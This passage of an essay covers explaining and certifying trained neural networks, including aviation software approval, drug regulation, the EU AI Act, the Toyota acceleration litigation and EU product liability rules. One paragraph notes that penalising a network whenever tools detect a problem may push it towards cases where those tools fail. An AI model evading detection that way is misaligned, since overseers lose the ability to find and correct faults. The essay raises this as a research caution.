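A trained network can have an advantage over an ordinary program. A network that turns one image into one braking command always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Checking it may still be extremely slow. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. The rest of the calculation is simple once someone knows which neurons are passing on their sums, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of such networks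 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Finding circuits is hard too. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest group of neurons, out of 100, that can do a task without the others. Trying every group would take about 10³⁰ tests. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2024 that many versions of this problem have no efficient general solution unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

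These results all concern the worst case. They show that any method will be slow or wrong on some programs or networks, but those may be ones that nobody would build. Katz and colleagues themselves were able to prove safety properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 neurons, because their method could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Rice's theorem is about programs in general, so it doesn't stop programmers from avoiding hard cases on purpose. Klein and colleagues, for example, designed the seL4 kernel so that they could verify it.

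A researcher looking for a circuit can likewise accept one that may not be the smallest. One method deletes a neuron, keeps the deletion if the network still does the task, and repeats this until no single remaining neuron can be deleted without the network failing. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 5,050 tests. The method may miss a smaller circuit, but the one it finds could be good enough for repairing a fault.

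The theorems therefore don't settle whether trained networks are harder to explain than hand-written programs, since both have intractable worst cases. People have to find out by trying how hard a network usually is to explain. The theorems do give a reason for caution about attackers and about training. If developers penalise a network whenever their tools detect something bad in it, training may push the network towards the cases where the tools fail.

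### When to stop paying

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues observed that the law does not require people to explain every decision. It usually requires an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, there is reason to suspect a mistake, and knowing about the mistake would do some good, such as allowing compensation. They thought AI systems should generally meet a similar standard. But engineers have to plan in advance what an AI system will record, whereas a person can be asked for reasons afterwards. They also warned that if every system had to explain every decision, companies might choose systems that are easy to explain but make worse decisions.

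Valérie Beaudouin and colleagues set out seven kinds of cost in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020). The costs include the work of designing the explanations, any loss of accuracy, the storage of records, and conflicts with privacy and trade secrets. They concluded that an explanation is socially useful only if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

The same rule can tell a company when to stop. It should buy another piece of analysis as long as

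expected harm before − expected harm after > cost of the analysis

where expected harm is the probability of each accident times the damage it would do, added up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that false braking in one company's cars will cause $8 million of harm. Engineers could replay the recordings and edit the images for $50,000, and expect to prevent $3 million of the harm. Tracing the features behind the fault would cost $400,000 and prevent another $1 million. A thorough explanation of the whole network would cost $10 million and prevent another $2 million. The company should pay for the replays and the tracing, but not the thorough explanation. It should also compare the tracing with other ways to spend the money. If limiting how hard the car can brake would cost $100,000 and prevent the same $1 million of harm as the tracing, without causing new crashes, the company should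 choose the limit instead.

If eight companies had the same problem with similar networks and could all use the thorough explanation, it would prevent $16 million of harm for $10 million. No single company would pay for it, though, so the companies would have to share the cost, or a government would have to pay, as governments do for air crash investigations.

A company may also count only the harm it expects to pay for. If injured people recover a tenth of their losses, tracing the features costs the company $400,000 and saves it only $100,000, so it won't do it, even though tracing them would prevent $1 million in losses. An injured driver with a $60,000 claim likewise has no financial reason to spend $200,000 on an expert, even if the expert's findings would prevent millions of dollars of harm to other people.

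Companies often cannot estimate what an analysis is worth before doing it, because its value depends on what it finds. Boeing's engineers could not have estimated the value of studying how small cracks join up, because they did not know that joined cracks could defeat the tear straps. The most valuable analyses may be those that reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

For a possible catastrophe, someone using the rule can get the answer they want by choosing the probability of an accident. If an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth $1 million, and preventing a one-in-10,000 chance is worth $100 million. Testing can seldom tell those two chances apart when a single failure would be a disaster. In such cases, it seems more sensible to set a maximum acceptable risk and require the developer to show that the system stays below it, whatever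 the analysis costs.

Preventing harm is only one reason to explain a decision. Many people would say that the court owed Eric Loomis an explanation of his COMPAS score, even if the explanation would not have changed his sentence or prevented mistakes in other cases.

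## Approving machines before they are used

Before a regulator approves a dangerous machine, its makers may have to explain how it works, show that they built it by a disciplined process, or measure how well it performs. Most approval rules require some of each. The mix matters for trained networks because their makers can measure performance and document much of the process but can explain little about how the networks work.

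### Tracing every line of flight software

Regulators approve aircraft software mainly by checking how it was developed. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. It has five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have, from level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software 26. None of these objectives is a maximum failure rate, since nobody could test whether software fails rarely enough for an airliner.

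Suppose an airliner must warn its pilots if they are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers start from this requirement and derive more detailed ones until they have one precise enough to program, such as "sound the alarm when the height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down." A programmer then writes a line of code to do this. The engineers keep records linking the line to the detailed requirement, and that requirement to the general one. They also write tests based on the requirements, not the code.

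Next they check how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, every statement must have run at least once. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the landing gear alarm:

| Below 500 feet | Gear not locked down | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in height, and the first and third only in the gear, so both conditions matter. For a decision with n conditions, engineers often need only n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, which means 21 instead of about a million when n is 20. If a line of code never runs in any test, they have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line may be one that shouldn't be there.

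The result is a documented reason for every line of code, but the reason can still be bad. For example, the function that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX did what its flawed specification required.

### Where a network breaks the chain

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) says that aviation's usual methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. It concludes that with a trained network, the links between requirements and implementation "are broken". Engineers can still write a requirement, such as recognising a runway from three miles away, and trace the ordinary code that multiplies inputs by weights. But they cannot derive a requirement for any particular weight, or show that the weights together will recognise runways.

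Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also of little use. Running hand-written code tests the decisions programmers put in it, but a network's decisions depend on its weights. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so a single picture may run nearly every line. Engineers could report almost complete coverage after one test without knowing how the network will handle the next picture.

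The FAA does not think this calls for new regulations, at least for networks that stop learning before they enter service. Its existing rules require equipment to perform its intended function and makers to keep the effects of failures acceptable. Engineers lack an agreed way to show that a network meets these requirements. The FAA plans to start with uses where a failure would be minor and move to more critical uses as it gains experience. In 2024 its officials thought that methods for highly critical uses might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes.

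SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have been working on such a standard since 2019. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slides for an FAA meeting, the first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it will exclude levels A and B. At level C, a failure might greatly increase the pilots' workload but should not crash the aircraft. Regulators want such failures to happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure could support that.

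The slides call the approach "performance-based". In effect, the committee has given up on tracing weights to requirements. Instead, engineers will have to control the data, measure the results and keep networks out of the most dangerous jobs. That seems sensible, but it postpones the hardest problem. The work has also been slow. The first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of publishing in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December, with supporting documents to follow in 2027.

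EASA, the European aviation regulator, has proposed a process it calls learning assurance, in which engineers set requirements for the data, control how they train the network, and then test it on data not used in training. The aim is to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA's guidance on explainability distinguishes what engineers and investigators need to know from what a pilot needs to know to use an output. A pilot may only need to see which part of the camera image the network identified as a runway.

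In November 2025 EASA opened its first formal proposal on AI for three months of public comment. It was the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation.

### Approving the engineers

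Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, shows that FAA officials mostly rely on people who understand the aircraft better than they do. The FAA appoints experienced engineers employed by the manufacturers to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf, and the manufacturers continue to pay them. In 1980 there were about three of these delegates for every member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were 11. A government audit in 1993 concluded that the delegates did between 90 and 95% of the regulatory work.

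The FAA delegated nearly all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. An internal review found that FAA staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or check that Boeing had met them. Downer argues that a bigger budget would not solve this, because the necessary judgement comes from years of work on the machine. Officials therefore assess whether the engineers are competent and honest, and trust them to assess the aircraft. He calls this second-order regulation.

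Official reviews have mostly dismissed the obvious conflict of interest, on the grounds that crashes ruin manufacturers too. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because a manufacturer's future may also depend on getting a new aircraft certified in time. The 737 MAX crashes later gave his doubts more weight. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported possible undue pressure, and in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegation.

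When the FAA approves a machine that its own staff do not understand, it delegates on the assumption that somebody at the manufacturer does. The engineers who train a network know things that outsiders do not, such as which data are unreliable and which training runs tend to go wrong. But however honest they are, they cannot vouch for the weights as a structural engineer can vouch for a wing.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

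Drug regulators have never insisted on knowing how a drug works. Since 1962, American law has required substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but not an explanation of how. The label must describe the mechanism or state that it is unknown. The label for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people should judge medical AI in much the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still do not know exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. London thinks it is a mistake to prefer a less accurate program because it is easier to explain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can make people too confident in a treatment that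 nobody has tested properly.

A heart trial supports London's point about explanations. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts also produce extra beats, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats. Many doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients given the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

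Accuracy isn't enough either, as another case shows. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. Future patients with asthma could have died if a hospital had used the prediction to send them home. The most accurate program was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule, or similar ones, without anyone being able to see them.

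The asthma rule would have improved the program's score in a test on old records. A randomised trial, in which some doctors used the program and others did not, might have revealed the danger, but only after harming patients. London accepts that a good prediction can be a poor guide to treatment, and wants people to validate each program for its intended use. Even so, reading the rule revealed this fault without putting patients at risk.

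Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, warned in 2019 of "intellectual debt", which builds up when people use answers without knowing why they are right. A single unexplained drug may cause little trouble, but drugs can interact, and there are far too many pairs to test each in a trial. Pharmacologists who know that the same liver enzyme breaks down two drugs can predict that one may affect the level of the other. If they don't know the mechanisms, they may discover the interaction only when patients fall ill.

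Zittrain expects similar trouble when AI systems act on each other's outputs. His example is a biology book whose price on Amazon rose above $23 million in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its own at about 1.2706 times the first. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $50 book passes $1 million after 42 rounds. Both rules were simple enough for anyone to understand, but the problem came from their interaction, as in Perrow's accidents. The example suggests that such problems would be much harder to foresee if nobody could read the rules.

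The comparison between networks and medicines is weaker in other ways too. A drug company sells the same molecule for years, whereas a developer may update a network's weights. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, now lets makers of medical AI agree some future changes with it in advance. But a network can become less accurate even if it doesn't change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

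London's comparison with drugs also depends on good trials. The FDA treats most medical AI as devices, not drugs, and makers usually need to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Few makers run randomised trials. If regulators took the comparison seriously, they would have to ask for much more evidence than they usually do.

Even good trials miss rare harms. By the 3/r rule, a side effect that none of 3,000 patients suffers could still affect almost one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore depend on reports made after approval. Merck knew exactly which enzyme its painkiller Vioxx blocked, but withdrew the drug in 2004, after five years on sale, because a later trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

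A risk of one in 1,000 may be acceptable to a patient who expects to benefit from a drug. The same risk would be far too high for an airliner. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car has not agreed to any risk. Drug approval is therefore a good precedent for a network that helps doctors read scans, but not for one that flies an aircraft.

### What the AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must write technical documentation covering its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, where the training data came from, and how the system performed in tests. The system must also keep logs automatically.

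The provider must tell customers how accurate the system is and what its known risks are. Customers must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must also include information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable".

None of these duties clearly requires anyone to explain the mechanism. A provider can meet most of them with what it already has from training, such as the data, settings and test scores. People also have a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. It must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Giving one could be fairly easy if a bank officer refused a loan partly because of a network's score. If the score alone determined the refusal, it is less clear what the bank would have to say, and courts may have to decide.

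These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In June, the EU's governments gave final approval to amendments that delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law professor Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments mainly provide more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

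Most of the duties do not apply directly to cars or aircraft. The Act instead requires EU bodies to take them into account when they write the rules for those industries, which is why EASA describes its proposal as a response to the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, the duties also no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the law on machinery.

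In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), fear that a forklift's automatic brake could fail to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver would have no record to help find out whether the sensors, the training data or something else was to blame. The machinery law that applies from January 2027 will require some self-learning machines to record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year. But this data is meant for authorities checking the machine and may not help the driver.

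### What safety engineers cannot get from a network

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that engineers who apply their usual methods to trained networks lack a complete specification. The training examples have to serve as one, and nobody can collect an example of every possible scene.

Engineers also cannot inspect a network to find out what the examples missed. The committee mentions a network that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. It recommends tools that show which parts of an image affected the answer, and tests that change the background. Such tools explain much less than a full account of the mechanism would, but they could expose this kind of mistake before anyone uses the network.

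For many machines, engineers promise safety only under stated conditions. A car might drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. But it may need another neural network to recognise fog, and that network makes mistakes too. Developers can train a network to detect unfamiliar objects and test it on some they left out of its training. However, they cannot check before the car is used whether those objects resemble the ones it will encounter on the road.

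The National Academies committee contrasts an error rate of 5%, which counts as excellent on a standard set of pictures, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers demand of some critical components. It considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive pictures. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in seven pictures in a row would be

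0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0000000008

which is already less than one in a billion. But a coat that blends into the background in one picture will probably do so in the next, so the committee's pessimism is justified even if its comparison is too simple.

The committee's main proposal is that developers list the situations a machine will face, set a target for each, and collect enough data to meet and check it, rather than rely on average scores. If only 100 of 10,000 test scenes show a wheelchair user at night, a network can fail in all 100 and still score 99%. The committee thinks the proposal would fundamentally change how people develop such networks. It would not solve the problem of situations that nobody had listed.

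### Where opacity is a new obstacle

Opacity is a new obstacle to approving the most critical aircraft software. Regulators accept such software without impossibly long tests because engineers can account for every line, but nobody can yet do this for a large network's weights. If regulators dropped this requirement for networks, they would need equally strong evidence of another kind, and nobody has proposed any that they accept for levels A and B. At lower levels, testing can provide more of the evidence, so opacity matters less.

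Opacity is not a new obstacle for medicines, and for medical AI the lack of good trials is usually a bigger problem than the lack of an explanation. Under the AI Act, opacity may make individual decisions harder to explain, but it should not prevent a provider from selling a well-documented system.

In the United States, nobody has to approve a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA intervenes mostly when something goes wrong. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show first that machines like these are safe enough. They could show part of this by meeting performance standards, which don't require anyone to understand a network. For example, a rule NHTSA adopted in 2024 requires automatic brakes to stop a car for vehicles and pedestrians in set tests. The brakes must also not engage hard when the car drives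 over a steel plate or between two parked cars. The tests for false braking do not include a metal fence beside the road, which triggered false braking in the Acuras in 2015.

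## Proving what went wrong after an accident

Suppose the braking car stops hard for the steel fence and another car hits it from behind, giving the driver whiplash. To get compensation from the manufacturer under product liability law, the driver normally has to prove that they suffered damage, that the car was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. In Europe, they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

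Medical records can show the injury, but the defect and its causal link to the injury can be hard to prove when the car's workings are opaque. The manufacturer may argue that the car reacted appropriately to something the driver didn't notice, or that the driver pressed the brake. Most of the evidence against these arguments is inside the car, which the manufacturer understands much better than the driver does.

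### Barrels, bottles and vaccines

Long before computers, courts heard cases in which the injured person could not show what had gone wrong. In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man who was walking past a warehouse in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell on him from a window. He could not know what had happened upstairs. The judges decided that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the owner had to offer another explanation or pay damages.

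A Coca-Cola bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a California waitress, as she was putting it in a refrigerator. She couldn't say what the bottling company had done wrong, but in 1944 the state's supreme court upheld the verdict in her favour. Many American courts now apply a similar rule to product defects. A jury may infer a defect, even if the claimant hasn't identified it, when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes don't fully account for it.

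The rule works well for bottles because everybody knows that they shouldn't explode, but it is less useful when people disagree about what usually causes an accident. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union faced that difficulty in the case of a Frenchman who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The court held that national judges could still find a defect and a causal link if the circumstantial evidence was serious, specific and consistent, but could not presume a link automatically from a fixed list of facts.

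Courts can trust a machine too much. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them based on shortfalls reported by faulty accounting software called Horizon. The defendants could not examine the software's workings, even though people had written it by hand.

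### What NASA looked for in Toyota's cars

The best-documented attempt to prove a software fault after an accident also involved hand-written code. From 2002, Toyota used sensors, a motor and a computer instead of a mechanical link to connect the Camry's accelerator pedal to its throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Some drivers later reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, and NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

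NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes an unusually thorough investigation. The team had Toyota's drawings, access to its engineers and more than 280,000 lines of source code, and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. It identified two ways in which the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording a fault code:

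- Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the pedal. They would need to have precisely the right resistances and occur in the right order.
- The main processor could open the throttle by mistake while still controlling fuel and ignition normally, and a second chip that monitored it could fail to notice.

In one customer's pedal, a tiny thread of tin had grown between two contacts and caused a short circuit. This could have been the first half of the first scenario, but the team found no sign that the second half was happening in real cars. It also found no path through the code that would lead to the second scenario. Complaints had not risen when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, although they did rise after publicity about the problem.

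NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, was less careful, and IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas, "Period."

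The team also noted that nobody could recover the software's state from before an incident. The crash recorder in a 2005 Camry didn't save even basic pre-crash data, such as the pedal position. If the software had failed and then restarted normally, there might be no evidence for an investigator to find.

### What the claimants' experts found

In 2007, Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry in Oklahoma when, by her account, it accelerated and would not stop. The car crashed, seriously injuring Bookout and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

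Experts for the people suing Toyota had seen the code by the time the case came to trial. *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that the company, which called its source code its "crown jewels", agreed to let them examine it under tight security. One of the claimants' lawyers planned to hire as many as 12 experts. Barr (2013) writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that from January 2012 he led a team of seven engineers, who worked in a secure room in Maryland for about 18 months.

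Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that controls machines, set out his theory of the Bookout crash in his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. According to Barr, the Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, or tasks, in turn. One, which he called Task X, read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle, and another moved the throttle to that position. The operating system kept a record in memory of which tasks were running, and a change to a single bit of that record could stop Task X. The throttle would then stay where it was, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

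Toyota had built in several protections against a fault like this. Barr argued that they had gaps:

- Task X also ran the main fail-safe programs, so these would stop when it did.
- A timer that was supposed to restart the computer after a software failure could not detect the loss of most tasks.
- The separate monitor chip would cut the engine's power when the driver pressed or released the brake. But if the driver's foot was already on the brake when Task X stopped, even lightly, the chip would act only after the foot came off completely.

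Engineers tested this by deliberately stopping software tasks in real cars. In one test, a Camry accelerated for about 30 seconds and reached more than 90 miles per hour, and no fail-safe stopped it.

Barr also challenged some of the information behind NASA's conclusions. Toyota had told NASA that the software used 41% of an area of memory called the stack, but Barr calculated that it could use 94%. If the stack overflowed, it could overwrite other data, perhaps including the record of running tasks. Barr also found that NASA had been wrong to believe that the main processor's memory corrected flipped bits automatically. NASA had never received the monitor chip's code.

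Even so, Barr could not say with certainty which fault had caused the crash. Each of the 24 tasks could have been running or stopped, which gives about 16.8 million (2²⁴) combinations, without counting differences in the car's speed or what the driver did next. Restarting the car would also have erased the evidence. He therefore relied partly on other facts. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and the car had taken longer to stop than it should have with the throttle closed.

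### What the verdict established

On 24 October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable. It awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same amount to Schwarz's family, according to the Associated Press report reproduced in *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (Bagnara, 2021). Toyota settled before the jury could decide whether to award punitive damages. *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of Toyota, reports that the carmaker later settled more than 250 other cases involving deaths and injuries.

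Barr's theory did not persuade NHTSA. In an assessment published in the Federal Register (2015), its investigators objected that he had not identified a specific defect or reproduced the failure in ordinary driving. They argued that nobody could test the theory scientifically if the number of possible tests was effectively infinite. Stopping Task X on purpose froze the throttle but did not suddenly open it. If Task X had been failing in cars on the road, it should also have left recognisable traces across the fleet, such as complaints about accelerators that did nothing, but the investigators found no such pattern. In its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (Federal Register, 2016), NHTSA repeated that nobody had found a specific, reproducible way for the software to cause unintended acceleration.

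The 2016 case also shows that crash records are easy to misread. A Lexus hit a building while parking, and its recorder seemed to show that the driver had pressed the brake and floored the accelerator at the same moment. Her husband took this to mean the data was corrupted. But the recorder registered the brake immediately, while its accelerator reading could be half a second old. A separate computer in the car showed that she had never pressed both pedals at once. NHTSA concluded that she had probably pressed the accelerator by mistake and moved to the brake too late.

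The jury and the regulator were answering different questions. NHTSA wanted a fault that would justify a recall, while the jury had to decide whether a software fault in one car was more likely than not. A simple formula shows how the answers could differ:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how much more likely the evidence is if the software failed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers in crashes like this press the wrong pedal 20 times as often as the software fails, so the odds of a software failure are 1 to 20. Bookout's car left long skid marks, which her lawyer said proved that she was braking. If such marks are 30 times as likely after a software failure as after a pedal mistake, the odds rise to 30 to 20, a probability of 60%, and she wins. If they are only ten times as likely, the odds are 10 to 20, or 33%, and she loses. Koopman (2014), who was the claimants' other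 software expert, reports that Toyota's lawyer suggested she had noticed she was pressing the wrong pedal and braked too late, which could also explain the marks.

The claimants' experts showed that Toyota's software had serious weaknesses and that its protections could fail to detect that a task had stopped. They didn't show that Task X stopped in Bookout's car. The jury made reasonable use of uncertain evidence to decide who should pay, but its verdict is not good evidence of how often the software failed.

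A federal judge had already decided that a similar case could go to a jury, although Ida St. John, whose Camry had crashed, could not identify the software fault either. Insurance Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reports that the judge dismissed her claims of negligence and of a manufacturing defect, but allowed her claims about the car's design and Toyota's failure to warn drivers.

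### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes claims like Bookout's easier. It replaces a directive from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026. (The original wording accidentally left out 9 December itself, which the European Union corrected in May.)

Under Article 9, someone who has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence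 it has.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds several presumptions, which require a court to treat something as proved unless the other side disproves it.

| What the claimant has to establish | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
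| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The directive's preamble also gives the exploding bottle as an example of the obvious malfunction in the third row. The last row is new and matters most for complicated machines.

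### A close reading of recital 48

A directive's recitals give the reasons for its rules. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create binding rules. Recital 48 explains when proof is excessively difficult, and both sides of the argument about machine learning can find support in it.

Courts must consider how complex the product, the technology, the data and the causal link are. The recital gives an innovative medical device as an example of a complex product, and machine learning as an example of a complex technology. Its examples of complex causal links are the link between a medicine or food and an illness, and any link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

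Under the recital, claimants who say that proof is too difficult should give arguments for this but do not have to prove it. In a claim about an AI system, they do not have to explain the system's specific characteristics, or how these make the causal link harder to establish. Without this rule, showing the difficulty might require an understanding of the network that they don't have.

That sentence begins with "For example" and illustrates a rule that applies to every complex product. Article 10 itself does not mention AI. A claimant in Bookout's position could fairly argue that if seven engineers could not identify the fault in 18 months, proof was excessively difficult, even though people had written every line of the code. A judge might still be quicker to agree in an AI case, because the recital mentions AI.

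A claimant who meets this condition still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The recital describes this as less than the high degree of probability that courts in many countries normally require, but it rejects a full reversal of the burden of proof. It is unclear how much the new rule will help claimants in Ireland, where they usually have to show only that something is more likely than not.

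### Defects that nobody could discover

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the manufacturer had it. If the manufacturer can still send updates to the product, the period of control continues after the sale. Countries may exclude this defence, within limits.

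The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered that the product was unsafe, so it is not enough for a manufacturer to show that no existing method would have found the fault among the opaque model's weights. If a test on roads with metal fences would have revealed the false braking, the defect was discoverable, even if nobody could have explained it. The directive's preamble also supports the injured person by stating that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.

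A harder case is a network that fails only in a rare combination of fog, low sun and an unusual lorry. Someone could have tested that scene, but nobody knew it mattered. If courts count as discoverable every failure that a test could have revealed, the defence will hardly ever succeed for software, because engineers can run software on any input they can think of. If courts instead ask which tests a well-informed engineer could have chosen, manufacturers will sometimes win.

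### The braking car in court

Under these rules, the injured driver from the opening example might not need much help with the hand-written controller. The driver could first argue that braking hard for a roadside fence is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer would probably reply that the car did what its designers intended, and that any system cautious enough to save lives will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

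The driver would then ask for the log, the code and the memo about the 1.5-second threshold. The log would prove that the computer applied the brakes. An expert could show that the program mistook a fence on a bend for an obstacle in the car's path, and that it would make the same mistake on every similar bend. The court would then know what happened, but would still have to decide whether people are entitled to expect better. The driver behind may also have been following too closely, but under the directive this would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured driver.

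If the car used the trained network, the driver could ask for the camera recording, the weights, the test results and earlier complaints. An expert could replay the recording with the fence's shadow removed and find that the car no longer brakes. Running the network on 1,000 recordings of similar fences might show that it brakes for 30 of them. The expert could then prove that the network caused the braking, and that it often makes this mistake, without explaining any of the weights.

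It would be harder to judge whether 30 mistakes in 1,000 make the car defective. A rival's network might make only five, but under the directive a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. The manufacturer might also show that its network detects more pedestrians than the rival's. An explanation of the weights would help if it showed that the company could have removed the mistake without missing any pedestrians. The driver could also get evidence of this by testing a later version of the network on the same recordings.

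The directive allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every car whose network has the same weights will make the same mistake in the same scene, so the first successful claim could make later ones much easier. A manufacturer that has since retrained its network could argue that the new version belongs to a different series.

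The driver would have a much weaker case if the car had kept no recording. Article 9 covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so the court could not penalise the manufacturer for withholding a recording that never existed. If the law required the car to keep a log and it didn't, the court would presume a defect. Otherwise the driver would have to use witnesses, similar complaints and perhaps tests on the same road to show that a defect was likely. The same would be true if the code were hand-written, as the Toyota case shows.

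Opacity is a bigger problem when a person acts on a network's output. Suppose a network misses a tumour on a scan, a tired doctor agrees with it, and the patient dies a year later. The patient's family has to show that the network's mistake was a defect, and that the doctor would otherwise have found the tumour in time. If the network misses 2% of tumours and doctors working alone miss 5%, a single miss doesn't obviously prove a defect. An explanation could help by showing, for instance, that the network ignored the tumour because of a mark left by one brand of scanner, a fault the network's maker could have corrected.

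### Whether networks need their own rules

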